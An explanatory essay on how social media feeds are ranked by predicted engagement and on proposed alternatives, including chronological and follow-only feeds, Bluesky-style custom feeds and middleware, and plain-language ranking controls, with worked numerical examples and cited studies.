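# Alternatives to engagement-based recommendation: chronological feeds, better behavioural signals and value-based ranking

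## How a feed is ranked and what harms are blamed on it

Most large online platforms use engagement-based ranking to decide what each user sees first. *Engagement* means an action a user takes on an item, such as a click, a like, a reply, a share, or time spent watching. The platform predicts how likely a user is to take each of these actions on each available post, video or product, and puts the items with the highest predictions at the top. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X (formerly Twitter) all work broadly like this.

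Critics blame engagement-based ranking for many harms, from teenagers losing sleep to hostility between political camps. Their proposed remedies range from showing posts in chronological order to ranking them by a written set of values. Each remedy changes a different part of the ranking system, so this section first explains how that system works.

### From inventory to feed

A recommender system is the software that selects and orders items. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a report by a working group of academics and people with industry experience, divides its work into four stages. Moderation removes items that break the platform's rules. Candidate generation narrows the remaining items, which can number in the billions, to a set small enough to examine closely. Ranking gives each item a score. Re-ranking then adjusts the order for secondary reasons, such as avoiding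 five posts in a row from one author. A user's *inventory* is the set of items that could go into their feed at a given moment, before ranking.

X publishes the code of its main feed, For You, so outsiders can follow its stages in some detail. According to the description X (2026) released in May, the feed draws on recent posts by accounts the user follows and on posts that a model picks from other accounts based on the user's past engagement. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, posts from blocked accounts and posts containing muted words. For each remaining post, a neural network then estimates the probability that the user will take each of fifteen actions. Eleven are signs of interest, such as liking, replying, reposting or following the author. The other four are marking the post "not interested", muting, blocking and reporting.

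These predictions rest mostly on past behaviour. According to *Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023), the two most important inputs in many cases are how often the user has engaged with similar items and how often other users have engaged with this one. Tom Cunningham wrote the note for the Integrity Institute, an association of people who have worked at social media companies.

The *ranking formula* turns the predictions into one number. At its core is a weighted sum:

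score = w₁ × P(action 1) + w₂ × P(action 2) + … + wₙ × P(action n)

Each P is the probability that this user will take that action on this item, and each w is a weight that the platform sets. Signs of interest get positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports get negative ones. The model learns the probabilities from data, but people choose the weights, and much of the dispute over feeds is about which weights to choose or what else to include in the sum. Some platforms train a neural network to produce the score directly, but Moehring and colleagues explain that staff must still first assign a value to each kind of past behaviour.

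X added its working weights to the public code on 13 August 2026, as Antipov reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like", 2026). JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of the same code, gives 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and −234 for a report. Each weight multiplies the predicted probability of an action, not a count of actions, so some readers were wrong to conclude that one report wipes out 468 likes. If the model puts the chance that a user will report a post at one in a thousand, the post loses 0.234 points in that user's feed, about what a 47% chance of a like would add. Rare actions need large weights to affect the score noticeably. The weights also change quickly. Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, found the like at 0.708 by early December, and the penalty on a predicted "not interested" at 55.72, up from 43.2 in August.

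The summed scores are then adjusted. In X's August code, according to JOPR, a second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, a third 43.75%, and so on down to a floor of 25%. Posts from accounts the user does not follow lose a quarter of their score. One little-seen post by a small account can be raised to around fifteenth place. The process selects 50 posts but shows the user 35, which leaves room for a final visibility check to remove some. Cunningham describes ranking across platforms as generally a weighted average of predicted engagement plus hundreds of tweaks. These depend on the type of media, the relationship between author and reader, or a *quality score*, a rating of the item that is the same for every user, such as how likely it is to be spam.

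### Four posts, one formula

Suppose a user opens a feed with four posts in its inventory. The platform weights a like at 1 and a reply at 10, the same ratio as in X's August code, and ignores every other action. The probabilities are invented.

| Post | Age | P(like) | P(reply) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a friend's photo | 10 minutes | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| B: an angry political post | 3 hours | 0.10 | 0.12 | 1.30 |
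| C: a local newspaper's explainer | 1 hour | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| D: a cat clip from an account the user does not follow | 5 hours | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.35 |

The political post scores 1 × 0.10 + 10 × 0.12 = 1.30. It ranks first by a wide margin even though the user is only half as likely to like it as the friend's photo, because the chance of a reply is six times as high. The feed's order is B, A, D, C. Taking a quarter off D's score, as X does for accounts the user does not follow, would lower it to 0.26 without changing the order.

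Changing the weight on replies can reorder the feed even if the user stays the same. With no weight on replies, the order would be D, A, B, C. Post B moves to first place once a reply counts for more than about 1.4 likes, and A moves above D once a reply counts for more than five. The sum doesn't include whether the reply is friendly or angry, or whether the newspaper got its facts right.

### What a platform maximises

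*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a write-up of a day-long workshop with staff from seven platforms, distinguishes four meanings of the common claim that platforms "maximise engagement".

| Level | What it is | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Company goal | A headline figure for the whole company or a team | Daily active users, revenue, share of views that go to rule-breaking posts |
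| Team goal | A team's results over 6 to 12 months, against a *holdout*: a random group of users who did not get the new features | Change in daily active users, views, quality |
| Launch test | An experiment, usually of one or two weeks, to decide whether to release a change | Change in clicks, views, quality |
| Weight in the formula | A term in the sum that ranks each item | P(click), predicted quality |

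The charge is largely true of the ranking formula but mostly untrue of the company as a whole. Executives care above all about *retention*, whether users keep coming back, and Cunningham writes that they would generally give up a substantial amount of engagement to get more of it. Most listed platforms report their number of active users every quarter, but he knows of none that reports total engagement. *Exploring Tradeoffs in Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms* (Arcamona, Bartolo and colleagues, 2023) goes further and denies that Instagram ranks posts to keep people on the app as long as possible. It gives Instagram's aim as "user value", which the company gauges from research and surveys as well as from activity. Several of the paper's authors worked at Instagram, so this is partly a company's account of its own motives. Moehring and colleagues stress that product teams lower in the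 company are rewarded for short-term gains in usage, and that more time on an advertising-funded platform means more revenue.

A ranking change can increase users' activity at first and reduce it later. Facebook once gave a random group of users a ranking formula with fewer quality terms, and the biggest effect came from removing those that demote clickbait and pages full of advertisements. Cunningham and colleagues report that these users were more active by most measures after a month, with about 0.4% more views, but less active after two years. In a two-week launch test, the quality terms would probably have appeared to reduce activity.

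A platform also can't directly calculate which weights bring the most people back. Experiments need many users and a long time, so a company can try only a few combinations of weights. Data from ordinary use are plentiful, but they mix the effect of a post with differences between the people who saw it.

### Why the platforms left chronological order

A *chronological feed* shows the newest posts first. Instagram and Twitter moved from chronological to ranked feeds in 2016. Facebook and LinkedIn also switched from other rules to ranking by predicted engagement, and Reddit did so in 2021.

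Instagram said it began ranking its feed because there were too many posts for users to see. They were missing 70% of the posts in their feeds, including almost half of the posts from close connections, according to Arcamona and colleagues. There was also a commercial reason. Cunningham estimates that engagement-based ranking typically increases daily active users by 1% to 9% and time spent by 10% to 99%, compared with a chronological feed. Not all of this gain comes from predicting engagement, because the experiments usually compare a platform's full formula, which includes quality terms, with a chronological feed that keeps some filters. Even the low end of these ranges is a large gain for a company that sells advertising.

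### Harms to the user

Moehring and colleagues sort the harms to individuals into four kinds. A feed can promote items that are harmful in themselves, such as encouragement to self-harm. It can lead to use that is harmful overall, such as compulsive scrolling, even if no single item is objectionable. It can introduce people to someone who then harasses them. It can also spread private material that someone else has posted.

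The evidence on compulsive use is strongest for adolescents. Long hours on social media cut into their sleep, and teenagers often report losing track of time late at night. The evidence that the ranking formula causes these long hours is weaker. Moehring and colleagues call the link plausible and ask for more research.

Feeds are also blamed for showing users things they would not have asked for. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study of 715 X users by Ziv Epstein and colleagues. The researchers measured each person's attachment to 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism, then scored the posts in that person's Following and For You feeds against the answers. Posts at odds with the user's values were more likely to appear in For You than posts in line with them. Epstein's explanation is that people engage more with posts they disagree with,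 and the ranking formula counts that engagement as interest. The comparison shows a mismatch with what users say they value, but not that they would be happier with the Following feed.

### Harms to society

Other harms affect people who may never use the app. Moehring and colleagues call these harms systemic and say they tend to be widespread, grow through feedback between the platform and other institutions, damage important rights or institutions, and be hard to undo.

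The main allegation is that feeds promote low-quality and false content. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, wrote in 2018 that people engage more with a post the closer it comes to breaking the rules, even when they say afterwards that they disliked it. Shiffman builds on this remark in *Feed Ranking and Social Harms*, arguing that if engagement rises as content gets more harmful, a formula that ranks by predicted engagement will put harmful content at the top and show more of it to users who respond to it. Her curve is a sketch with no data points, but there is some stronger evidence. An internal Facebook analysis from 2019 found higher predicted engagement for posts that the company's own system scored as low quality. The Integrity Institute checked the 20 most-viewed posts and links that Facebook disclosed over 2021 and 2022, and found that between 60% and 80% failed a basic test,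 for example because the account was anonymous or had copied the material.

Ranking can produce a negative correlation between quality and engagement like the one from 2019. Suppose the two are unrelated across all available posts, but the formula penalises low quality. A low-quality post then reaches people only if it is very engaging, so quality and engagement will look negatively related among the posts people see. Cunningham could not tell from the leaked document whether the Facebook analysis covered available posts or seen ones. He still thinks the underlying relation is real, as did many participants in the 2024 workshop.

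He also gives a small model of how it could arise. Honest publishers choose the most clickable true headline, while dishonest publishers choose from all possible headlines. Readers learn to distrust headlines that seem too good but cannot tell the two kinds of publisher apart, and eventually every headline above some threshold of appeal is equally worth a click. If there are equal numbers of each kind of publisher, a headline with twice the threshold appeal is true half the time, and one with four times the threshold appeal is true a quarter of the time. Headlines below the threshold are all true, so every false headline is among those people click most.

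The other major harm blamed on feed ranking is hostility. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, in which posts about the opposing political side got about twice as many shares as posts about the author's own side. Experiments on Twitter have since found that its ranking amplified anger. It is much less clear whether any of this makes a country more polarised, and research on social media and polarisation in general has mixed results. One obstacle is that most experiments change the feeds of individual users. If newspapers and politicians write more aggressively because the ranking formula rewards it, users in both groups of the experiment see the result, so comparing the groups doesn't measure this effect.

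Platforms have a business reason to deal with some of these problems but not others. Clickbait and scams disappoint people, and Cunningham finds that demoting them often raises long-run retention. Reducing what he calls sensitive content (nudity, abuse, hate speech, hyper-partisan politics) often lowers retention, and users rate this content more favourably in surveys than the platforms had hoped. Companies still limit it, out of conviction or because advertisers and regulators object.

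### Three families of remedy

Legislators in 35 US states introduced more than 75 bills on social media algorithms in 2023 and 2024, by Moehring and colleagues' count, and many attempts at regulation have tried to restrict ranking or personalisation outright. Such restrictions belong to the first of three families of remedies, which stops platforms from ordering posts by predicted engagement. Instead, the feed shows posts chronologically, includes only accounts the user follows, or lets users choose their own ranking. Chronological order is also a ranking rule. It sorts posts only by time, which most benefits the accounts that post most often. The second family keeps the engagement predictions but improves what goes into them, with better-chosen weights, quality scores, "see less" buttons, and surveys that ask whether a particular post was worth the user's time. The third, value-based ranking,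 scores posts by how well they serve named aims such as civility or accuracy. One version promotes posts that win approval from people who usually disagree with each other.

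## The case for chronological and follow-only feeds

The simplest alternative to engagement-based ranking is a list of posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. Some smaller services still work this way. The best known is Mastodon, a Twitter-like network of independently run servers whose software comes from a non-profit organisation. Mastodon argues on its website that users know best what they want to see, and it offers them a home feed with "no algorithms or ads to waste your time".

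### What supporters value

Anyone can check whether a chronological feed is working, because a missing or out-of-order post from a followed account means something has gone wrong. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Decentralized Social Feed Curation on Mastodon*, interviewed 11 Mastodon users, eight of whom liked the chronological order because it is transparent. One could return after 12 hours away and see exactly what she had missed. Another liked knowing that whatever a friend posted would show up. The researchers recruited these people on Mastodon, so the interviews help explain why some users like chronological order but can't be used to estimate how many people would.

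Other ranking rules can be predictable too. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, showed 1,250 people a feed of political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms, without explaining the algorithm. Participants then guessed which of two new posts it would rank higher. They did well, even with some algorithms that use large language models, when the algorithm ranked posts by a single familiar concept and applied it much as a person would. When any of these conditions was missing, their guesses were close to random, even for algorithms as simple as a word count. A formula like X's is hard to follow because it combines so many predictions.

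Supporters also value privacy. A chronological feed needs only the time of each post and the list of accounts the user follows, so a platform can run one without recording which posts users linger on. It may still collect that data for advertising.

Chronological feeds also reward provocation less. In the earlier four-post example, the angry political post came first because the user was likely to reply to it. In a chronological feed, replies don't move a post up.

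A feed limited to followed accounts also has an end, because those accounts publish only so much in a day. A reader can scroll back to the last post they saw, which at least one Mastodon app marks, and stop there. A feed that recommends posts from the whole platform has no such stopping point.

Finally, users decide what they see by choosing which accounts to follow. The documentation for Hubzilla, another service with a chronological feed, says "you, the user, are the algorithm". Many Instagram users feel they have lost this control. "We followed people because we wanted to see them, then you hid them," one complained in a comment quoted in Hello Partner's *Head of Instagram faces huge backlash from influencers*. Recommendations have filled more of Meta's feeds over time. They made up about 15% of what people saw on Facebook in 2022, and Mark Zuckerberg expected about 30% by the end of 2023,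 according to Platformer's *Instagram walks back its changes*.

### Four changes that people run together

The blog post *On the Mastodon algorithm* criticises the use of the word "algorithm" for two separate steps, selecting posts and arranging them. Chronological order arranges posts, while a follow-only rule selects them, and a platform can adopt either without the other. People often confuse these with two other proposals, ranking posts without personal data (for example, by overall popularity) and having human editors choose them.

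The table applies each rule to the four posts from the previous section: a friend's photo (A, ten minutes old), an angry political post (B, three hours), a local newspaper's explainer (C, one hour) and a cat clip (D, five hours). The user follows the accounts that posted A, B and C. For the last two rows, suppose that A has 12 likes across the platform, B has 900, C has 40 and D has 50,000, and that the editors want reliable news with some light relief.

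| Rule | Feed |
|---|---|
| Engagement-based ranking, all accounts | B, A, D, C |
| Time order, all accounts | A, C, B, D |
| Engagement-based ranking, followed accounts only | B, A, C |
| Time order, followed accounts only | A, C, B |
| Overall popularity, all accounts | D, B, C, A |
| Human editors | C, D |

Limiting the feed to followed accounts removes the cat clip but leaves the angry post on top. Ranking by popularity requires no profile of the user, but it still favours provocative posts and puts the friend's photo last. Editors can reward accuracy, which is not a factor in the other rules, but they can't know that this user cares about a particular friend's photo.

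The benefits in the previous section therefore come from different changes. Sorting by time stops replies from moving a post up the feed, and showing only followed accounts gives the feed an end. The privacy benefit comes from no longer making predictions about each user, so ranking posts by popularity would provide it as well as sorting them by time.

Products combine these rules in different ways. Reddit's "Hot" feed applies the same formula for everyone, based on a post's age, votes and comments. *Bonsai* (2025), a paper about a feed-building tool, classes it as generic but driven by engagement. Instagram's optional Following feed shows only followed accounts, newest first, according to Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system*. In December 2026, Instagram also began giving US teenagers a feed without recommendations in both Home and Reels, according to Ubergizmo's *Instagram’s New Feed Gives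 US Teens An Algorithm-Free Option Adults Still Want* (2026). Removing recommendations changes which posts can appear, but does not in itself put them in time order.

### How Mastodon works today

Mastodon has several feeds, and most people spend their time in the home feed. It shows posts and replies from accounts the user follows, posts with hashtags they follow, and posts that followed accounts have "boosted", or reshared, with the newest first. The local feed shows public posts from everyone on the user's server. The federated feed adds public posts that the server has picked up from other servers. Both are also chronological. The explore feed instead ranks posts by a "trending score" based on their age and on how many people have boosted or favourited them.

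Boosts weaken the claim that provocation earns no extra reach in a chronological feed. The platform doesn't promote posts that make people angry, but those posts can still spread widely if enough users boost them to their followers.

Users can adjust their feeds with their own rules. Some people Liu and colleagues interviewed grouped accounts into lists, each with its own feed, or turned on notifications for people whose posts they didn't want to miss. Mastodon 5.0, released on 2 December (Mastodon, 2026), lets users create custom feeds and switch between them from the sidebar. It also lets apps filter boosts, quoted posts and replies out of the home feed, according to AlternativeTo's *Mastodon 5.0 RC2 updates registration, feeds and federation* (2026). Hubzilla offers similar filters, for example by event, forum or saved folder.

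Mastodon remains small. *Mastodon 5* (Tsai, 2026) quotes figures from the blogger Matt Birchler showing that Mastodon gained more than two million active users in the month after Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022. By the following summer it had about 1.1 million, and after another brief rise the number has slowly declined. The chronological feed may have put some people off, but these figures can't show that. New users also have to choose a server before joining, which one of Liu and colleagues' interviewees called "probably the single biggest stumbling block".

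### Recency rewards frequent posting

Aviv Ovadya argues in the Belfer Center's *Can Algorithmic Recommendation Systems Be Good For Democracy?* (2022) that a chronological feed is itself a simple recommendation system. Every such system rewards some behaviour, and a chronological feed rewards posting often.

Suppose a user follows 40 friends who each post once a day and five brands that each post 16 times a day. The brands supply 80 of the day's 120 posts, or two-thirds of a chronological feed. If they double their output, their share rises to 80%. An engagement-based feed can curb this by lowering the scores of an author's later posts, as X does.

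Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, fitted a model to Italian Twitter users' retweets of politicians and news outlets from 2018 to 2022. They found signs that under Twitter's ranking, accounts that posted more became more visible, but less than proportionally. In a chronological feed, doubling an account's posts would double its visibility.

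Even so, in a simulated switch to a chronological feed, users spread their retweets more evenly over the accounts they already retweeted. Twitter's ranking had been steering people towards accounts that similar users favoured, and removing that effect mattered more than the advantage chronological order gives frequent posters. The model leaves out posts by friends and takes each account's posting rate as given, so it can't show what would happen if politicians and newspapers posted more to exploit the new rule.

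A chronological feed can reduce flooding by limiting how many posts it shows from each account. With a limit of two a day, the five brands in the example would supply ten posts out of 50, and posting more would gain them nothing. The feed would still be easy to understand and would need no personal data. It would no longer show every post, but an app could put the extra ones behind a link. *Taking control of your timeline*, a post on a forum for developers of Mastodon-like services, describes a tool that groups the last few hours of a home feed by author. Lists also help, because a user can keep friends in one feed and brands in another.

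Ovadya's wider objection is that time order does too little about divisive content, because sensational posts attract attention under any ranking rule. Messaging services such as WhatsApp show messages in time order, yet in Kenya, India and Brazil they have many of the same problems as social media. Ovadya accepts that a chronological feed removes one harmful feedback loop, in which ranking gives sensational posts still more attention, but wants platforms to go further and promote posts that bridge divides. The WhatsApp comparison supports the claim that time order isn't enough, but it is weak evidence of how much time order would help on Facebook or X, because private message groups differ from public feeds in many other ways.

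### Missed posts and unknown accounts

A chronological feed also favours whatever people post shortly before the user opens the app. If the user whose feed gets 120 posts a day reads the newest 30 once a day, they see only about the last six hours and miss the other 90 posts, however good they are. *Platform architecture determines whether recommendation algorithms can shape information quality* (2026), a simulation study, makes the same point about quality, but notes that popularity ranking has a similar weakness, because posts that catch on early keep gaining popularity and crowd out newer ones, whatever their merits.

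The problem is worse for people with friends in other time zones. The blog post *Alternative timelines in Mastodon* says that someone who logs in at the same time each day rarely sees posts made while they were asleep. Some Mastodon users respond by boosting their own posts several times a day, which annoys followers who see the same post repeatedly. Liu and colleagues found that people valued time order most when they checked their feeds often. After a longer absence, some wanted an algorithm to pick out what they had missed.

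New accounts struggle to reach readers in a strict follow-only feed, because a post reaches only people who already follow its author, unless someone boosts it or it carries a hashtag that others follow. Five of the 11 interviewees went to Mastodon's federated feed to find new accounts or interesting posts, but the user guide Fedi.Tips calls that feed "an absolute nightmare to comprehend" on large servers.

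Liu and colleagues then gave ten other Mastodon users a tool that mixed posts from followed accounts with local and trending posts. Nine gave followed accounts high priority, but seven also included some trending posts. Most of this small group wanted some help discovering posts, even though Mastodon is known for its chronological feed.

Ranking doesn't always help newcomers either. *Whose Posts Get Ranked* (2026) compares posts with identical text in custom feeds on Bluesky, another Twitter-like network, where users can choose feeds built by others. When the copies were posted within 30 minutes of each other, authors new to a feed were 27 percentage points less likely to have theirs shown at all.

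Follow-only feeds suit some services much better than others. Bundtzen points out in *Suggested for You* that chronological order was never an obvious default for YouTube or TikTok. Many people open a short-video app to see clips from strangers, and if they follow nobody, a follow-only feed is empty. Showing the newest videos from everyone would recreate Mastodon's federated feed on a far larger scale.

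### Instagram's objection

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, defended ranking at a press briefing in September 2026, while Australia was consulting on a law that would make platforms prompt users to turn it off. *Instagram chief thinks a chronological feed is 'much worse'* (Schoon, 2026) quotes him as saying that the average user's experience "gets much worse" with a chronological feed. He said that companies, brands and publishers overwhelm the feed and drown out creators, "and then your friends get drowned out even more". He also said that engagement can fall by as much as 50% and that satisfaction scores drop sharply, according to The Next Web's *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*. *Instagram Chief warns against eliminating algorithms* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that creators would suffer too, because many rely on the app to find an audience.

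Critics answer that less use may be good. *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* (Hutchinson, 2026) suggests that less scrolling could be a net benefit to society even if it costs platforms money. The Next Web points out that Australian legislators see time on the platform as part of the harm, so the drop in use that Mosseri warns about is what they hope to achieve. Mosseri gave no figures on wellbeing or on whether people regret the time they spend.

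This argument answers the engagement figures well, but it is weaker against the fall in satisfaction. If people say they like the chronological feed less, that counts against it regardless of how much time they spend on it. How much it counts depends on how far satisfaction fell and what Instagram asked users, and The Next Web reports neither.

The Next Web accepts that posts from brands and publishers can crowd out those from friends, but blames Instagram for encouraging professional accounts to post so much by rewarding them for it. Even if that is true, a plain chronological feed would give these accounts little reason to stop. A limit on posts per account would address the problem more directly. Instagram users can also view a feed of friends they have added to a Favorites list, but they have to set up the list themselves. When Instagram brought back its chronological option in 2022,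 users had to select it again each time they wanted to use it.

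## The case for letting users choose their own ranking

A chronological feed still gives everyone the same ranking rule. Supporters of user choice think the real fault is that one company chooses the ranking for everybody, whether it sorts posts by time or by predicted replies.

In *Bluesky and the AT Protocol* (2024), the developers of the Bluesky network blame "centrally controlled, opaque algorithms" rather than algorithms in general. They point out that good recommendations help people, especially newcomers, find accounts to follow. They want a "marketplace of algorithms", where anyone can offer a ranking and users pick the one they prefer.

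The argument relies partly on competition. Someone who dislikes a platform's only feed can put up with it or leave, and leaving means losing touch with the people they know there. If several providers rank the same posts, users can switch to a different ranking and keep those connections. A provider whose feed annoys people can then lose them to another provider.

### Custom feeds

On Bluesky, anyone can build a feed and offer it to everyone else. The program that picks the posts, called a *feed generator*, runs on its maker's own server or on that of a feed-building service. Bluesky's *Custom Feeds*, a guide for developers, describes how it works:

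1. The generator usually listens to the public stream of new posts on the network and stores the ones it may need. Most feeds can delete posts after 48 hours.
2. When a user opens the feed, Bluesky sends the generator a signed request that identifies the user.
3. The generator returns an ordered list of post addresses, without the posts themselves.
4. Bluesky looks up each post, adds the text, author and like counts, and displays the result in the app.

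Greenwood and Garg (2026) explain in *Paper Skygest* that Bluesky places no limits on how the generator makes its list. Their own feed shows posts from accounts the user follows about academic papers, newest first. A post qualifies if it links to a site that hosts papers or contains at least three keywords typical of paper announcements. A generator for local news would return only C, the newspaper's explainer, from the four posts in the earlier example, whatever score the platform's own formula gave it.

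In *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (Zhou, Wang and Zhang, 2026), 24 people who make feeds described their work. All but three used tools such as SkyFeed and Graze, which let people assemble rules without running a server. Most feeds match keywords, but some have more inventive rules. One art feed features artists with few followers, and another feed lets users add a post by replying to it with a particular word.

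### Middleware

Custom feeds put an older proposal into practice. In 2020 the political scientist Francis Fukuyama and five co-authors proposed *middleware*, third-party software that ranks or filters a platform's content for the user. As Zhou and colleagues describe it, a ranking provider would read the platform's posts and return them in its own order, while a moderation provider would report whether a post fits its rules. A civil rights organisation could offer a feed built around racial justice, a news outlet could add fact checks, and another provider could offer a family-friendly version of the platform.

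The proposal also has a political aim. When a few companies decide what everyone sees, a government that wants to suppress some speech only has to pressure those companies. Having many independent providers would make this harder.

Full middleware needs the platform's cooperation. A browser extension can work without permission, but it can rearrange only the posts the platform has already delivered. By contrast, feed generators on Bluesky can draw on every public post.

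Running a feed also means paying for servers, and most feed makers are unpaid hobbyists. The developer of one widely used tool told Zhou and colleagues that about 150 sponsors once covered most of his server costs, but donations no longer do. The owner of a large news feed earned $2,000 to $3,000 from advertisements in a year and gave about half to related software projects.

### Controls in plain language

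The largest platforms have kept their own ranking and let users ask for changes to it. In *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*, Hutchinson (2026) reports that Facebook launched a tool for this on 13 October 2026. Users can tell a chatbot what they want in ordinary language, or add and remove topics from the list of interests the system has inferred. Facebook says the changes take effect immediately in the main feed and in Reels, its short videos. When someone taps "Interested" or "Not interested", Facebook may now ask what they liked or disliked about the post.

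Instagram has a similar tool called Your Algorithm. It began as a test in Reels in October 2025 and has since reached the Explore page and the main feed, according to Social Media Today. On Threads, Meta's Twitter-like network, users can make temporary requests, such as for more posts about basketball during a live game. These requests last three days, according to PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days*.

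In *CLEAR*, Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues (2026) describe the system they built at Meta to run Instagram's tool. A language model reads a user's recent activity and proposes interests in ordinary words. The system discards interests that have too little support in the user's activity and shows the user some of the rest. If the user removes "reality TV" and adds "painting", the system stores both edits separately from the interests it inferred, so later inferences can't overwrite them. It then searches for painting videos, temporarily raises their scores, and may reserve a few of the top positions for them. It also counts how many the user has seen recently, so that painting doesn't dominate the feed.

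In a review, 393 users rated about 88.5% of the displayed interests as accurate. Guo and colleagues also removed parts of the system, one after another, for random groups of users and measured how well it delivered videos on a newly added interest the same day. Removing the special search for matching videos lowered this measure by 13.7 percentage points, and removing the extra ranking terms lowered it by 8.7 points, although these sizes depend on the order of removal. An edit that only reordered posts the system had already found would therefore achieve much less.

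Another team at Meta built a tool that takes typed requests, voice commands and taps. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Shape Your Feed*, give the formula that combines a request with the usual ranking:

final score = α × match with the request + (1 − α) × predicted engagement

The match is positive for posts the user asked for and negative for posts they wanted to avoid. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the request counts. Suppose the user in the earlier example asks for more local news and fewer political arguments. The table uses the engagement scores from that example and made-up match values.

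| Post | Engagement | Match | Final score, α = 0.2 | Final score, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: friend's photo | 0.40 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| B: angry political post | 1.30 | −1 | 0.84 | 0.15 |
| C: local newspaper's explainer | 0.16 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| D: cat clip | 0.35 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.18 |

With α at 0.5, the newspaper's explainer comes first and the angry post last. With α at 0.2, the angry post stays on top, although the user has asked for fewer posts like it. Xu and colleagues add a second rule that removes any post whose match falls below a threshold, which could exclude B however engaging it is. The company still sets both α and the threshold, so a plain-language control, unlike a custom feed, gives users only as much influence as the company allows.

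### Feeds built from a written description

In several research systems, users define their whole feed by describing it in writing. In *Bonsai*, a language model turns the description into a list of sources and rules for what to include, then scores posts against the rules. The user decides how much relevance, recency and popularity count. In *PILOT* (2025), the language model tags posts by topic and helps users express what they want, but never scores or reorders posts.

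Fifteen Bluesky users tried Bonsai for several weeks and built 36 feeds. Four put in a lot of work and found it worthwhile. Five were satisfied after minimal edits. The other six were dissatisfied with their first feed and either stopped using it or built a different one. Some preferences were hard to put into words, such as one user's wish for posts that matched their sense of humour.

People also leave out things that seem obvious to them. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 400 people in the United States to describe a feed. Half then answered a language model's questions about the feed's purpose, topics and tone, while the other half wrote a second description using written guidance. One participant in the first group had asked for news about "my community", and their answers showed that this meant northeast Ohio.

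Of those interviewed, 48% preferred the resulting feed and 29% the one from their own first description. Some disliked the interview feed because it was repetitive. Written guidance made little difference, with 33% preferring the second feed and 28% the first. Participants judged the feeds in one sitting, using a stored set of posts, so the study measured first impressions rather than lasting use.

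Even a good description of what a user wants to see goes out of date. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, tested a browser extension for YouTube Shorts with 15 people over ten days. Everyone could tell it what they wanted to see more or less of, but only one group was prompted to do so while watching. People in that group refined their preferences 11.5 times on average, compared with 0.14 times in the other group. Videos they wanted to see made up 49.3% of their feeds, compared with 20.3% for the others. The study was small and short, but it suggests that people who rarely adjust a feed on their own will do so when asked at the right moment.

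Typed requests can also work outside social media. In *CTRL-Rec* (2025), 19 users of the film site Letterboxd felt more in control and more satisfied with a plain-language tool than with traditional controls. *Interactive Recommendation Agent with Active User Commands* (2025) reports greater user satisfaction in a three-month live test on the homepage of a large Asian shopping platform.

### How many people use the controls

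Industry staff at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues wrote up said that, on most platforms, at most a few percent of users use ranking controls other than the follow button. Research on Twitter in 2022 estimated that 1% to 10% of users had opted out of the algorithmic feed. The same year, Facebook found that people used negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones.

Defaults strongly affect whether people use a setting. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, 0.72% of users turned on a setting that hides like counts on posts when they had to do it themselves, while 35% left it on when it was the default. This implies that 65% turned it off, so people will change a setting if they dislike the default enough and know how.

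Platforms have tried to get more people to use controls by introducing them at sign-up, prompting users during a session, and putting a control on every post. Cunningham and colleagues report that one platform increased use up to tenfold with methods like these. A tenfold increase would raise a control's use from 0.5% of users to 5%.

Use is also low on Bluesky, which advertises choice as one of its main attractions. Quelle and Bovet's *Bluesky* (2024) found that 139,000 of 5 million users, or about 3%, had ever liked a custom feed. By January 2026, Zhou and colleagues had counted 88,302 feeds by 41,955 makers, or about one maker for every 800 accounts. These feeds had 1.3 million likes, so at most 4% of accounts had liked one. About 44% of the feeds had no likes, and 121 had more than 1,000.

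Likes understate use, because people can open a feed regularly without liking it. Greenwood and Garg can see who visits their own feed, and it averaged 1,029 users a day between March and September 2025. About half of the people who got past the first few visits hardly returned after the first week. Many of the rest became regulars, and around 810 people a week used the feed on at least five days.

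Use may be low partly because good feeds are hard to find. One feed maker told Zhou and colleagues that new Bluesky users see the same top feeds as two years earlier, all of them in English. Another had sent thousands of messages to tell people about feeds.

### Whether the buttons work

People have little reason to press a button if nothing seems to happen. One participant in the *Bonsai* study kept asking Twitter to show less of something and kept seeing it. Another had the same complaint about Bluesky's "show less" button. A third had muted 30 keywords on Bluesky and still saw politics. That participant found that "not interested" worked well on Twitter, however.

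These impressions can't show what a button does, because users never see the feed they would have had without pressing it. An audit would need to compare accounts with the same history, only some of which press the button. Meta's Instagram experiment is better evidence because it compared random groups, but the company was testing its own system, and the figures above concern topics that users added. For topics that users removed, Guo and colleagues report that the topic reappears less often when the system also demotes similar posts.

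A button can also fail because a tap is ambiguous. Xu and colleagues point out that "show less" doesn't reveal whether the user dislikes the topic, the author or the tone. Facebook's new follow-up questions could help if people answer them.

### If few people choose

Critics can object that letting users choose their own ranking can't do much good if most people ignore the option. Supporters can reply that users don't have to design a feed themselves. One person can build a feed that thousands of others use, and picking a ready-made one takes a few taps. The Compass study and the tenfold increase also suggest that current low use is partly due to poor design.

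Even so, if only 5% of people use a control, the other 95% still get the platform's default feed, so user choice can add to a good default but can't replace one.

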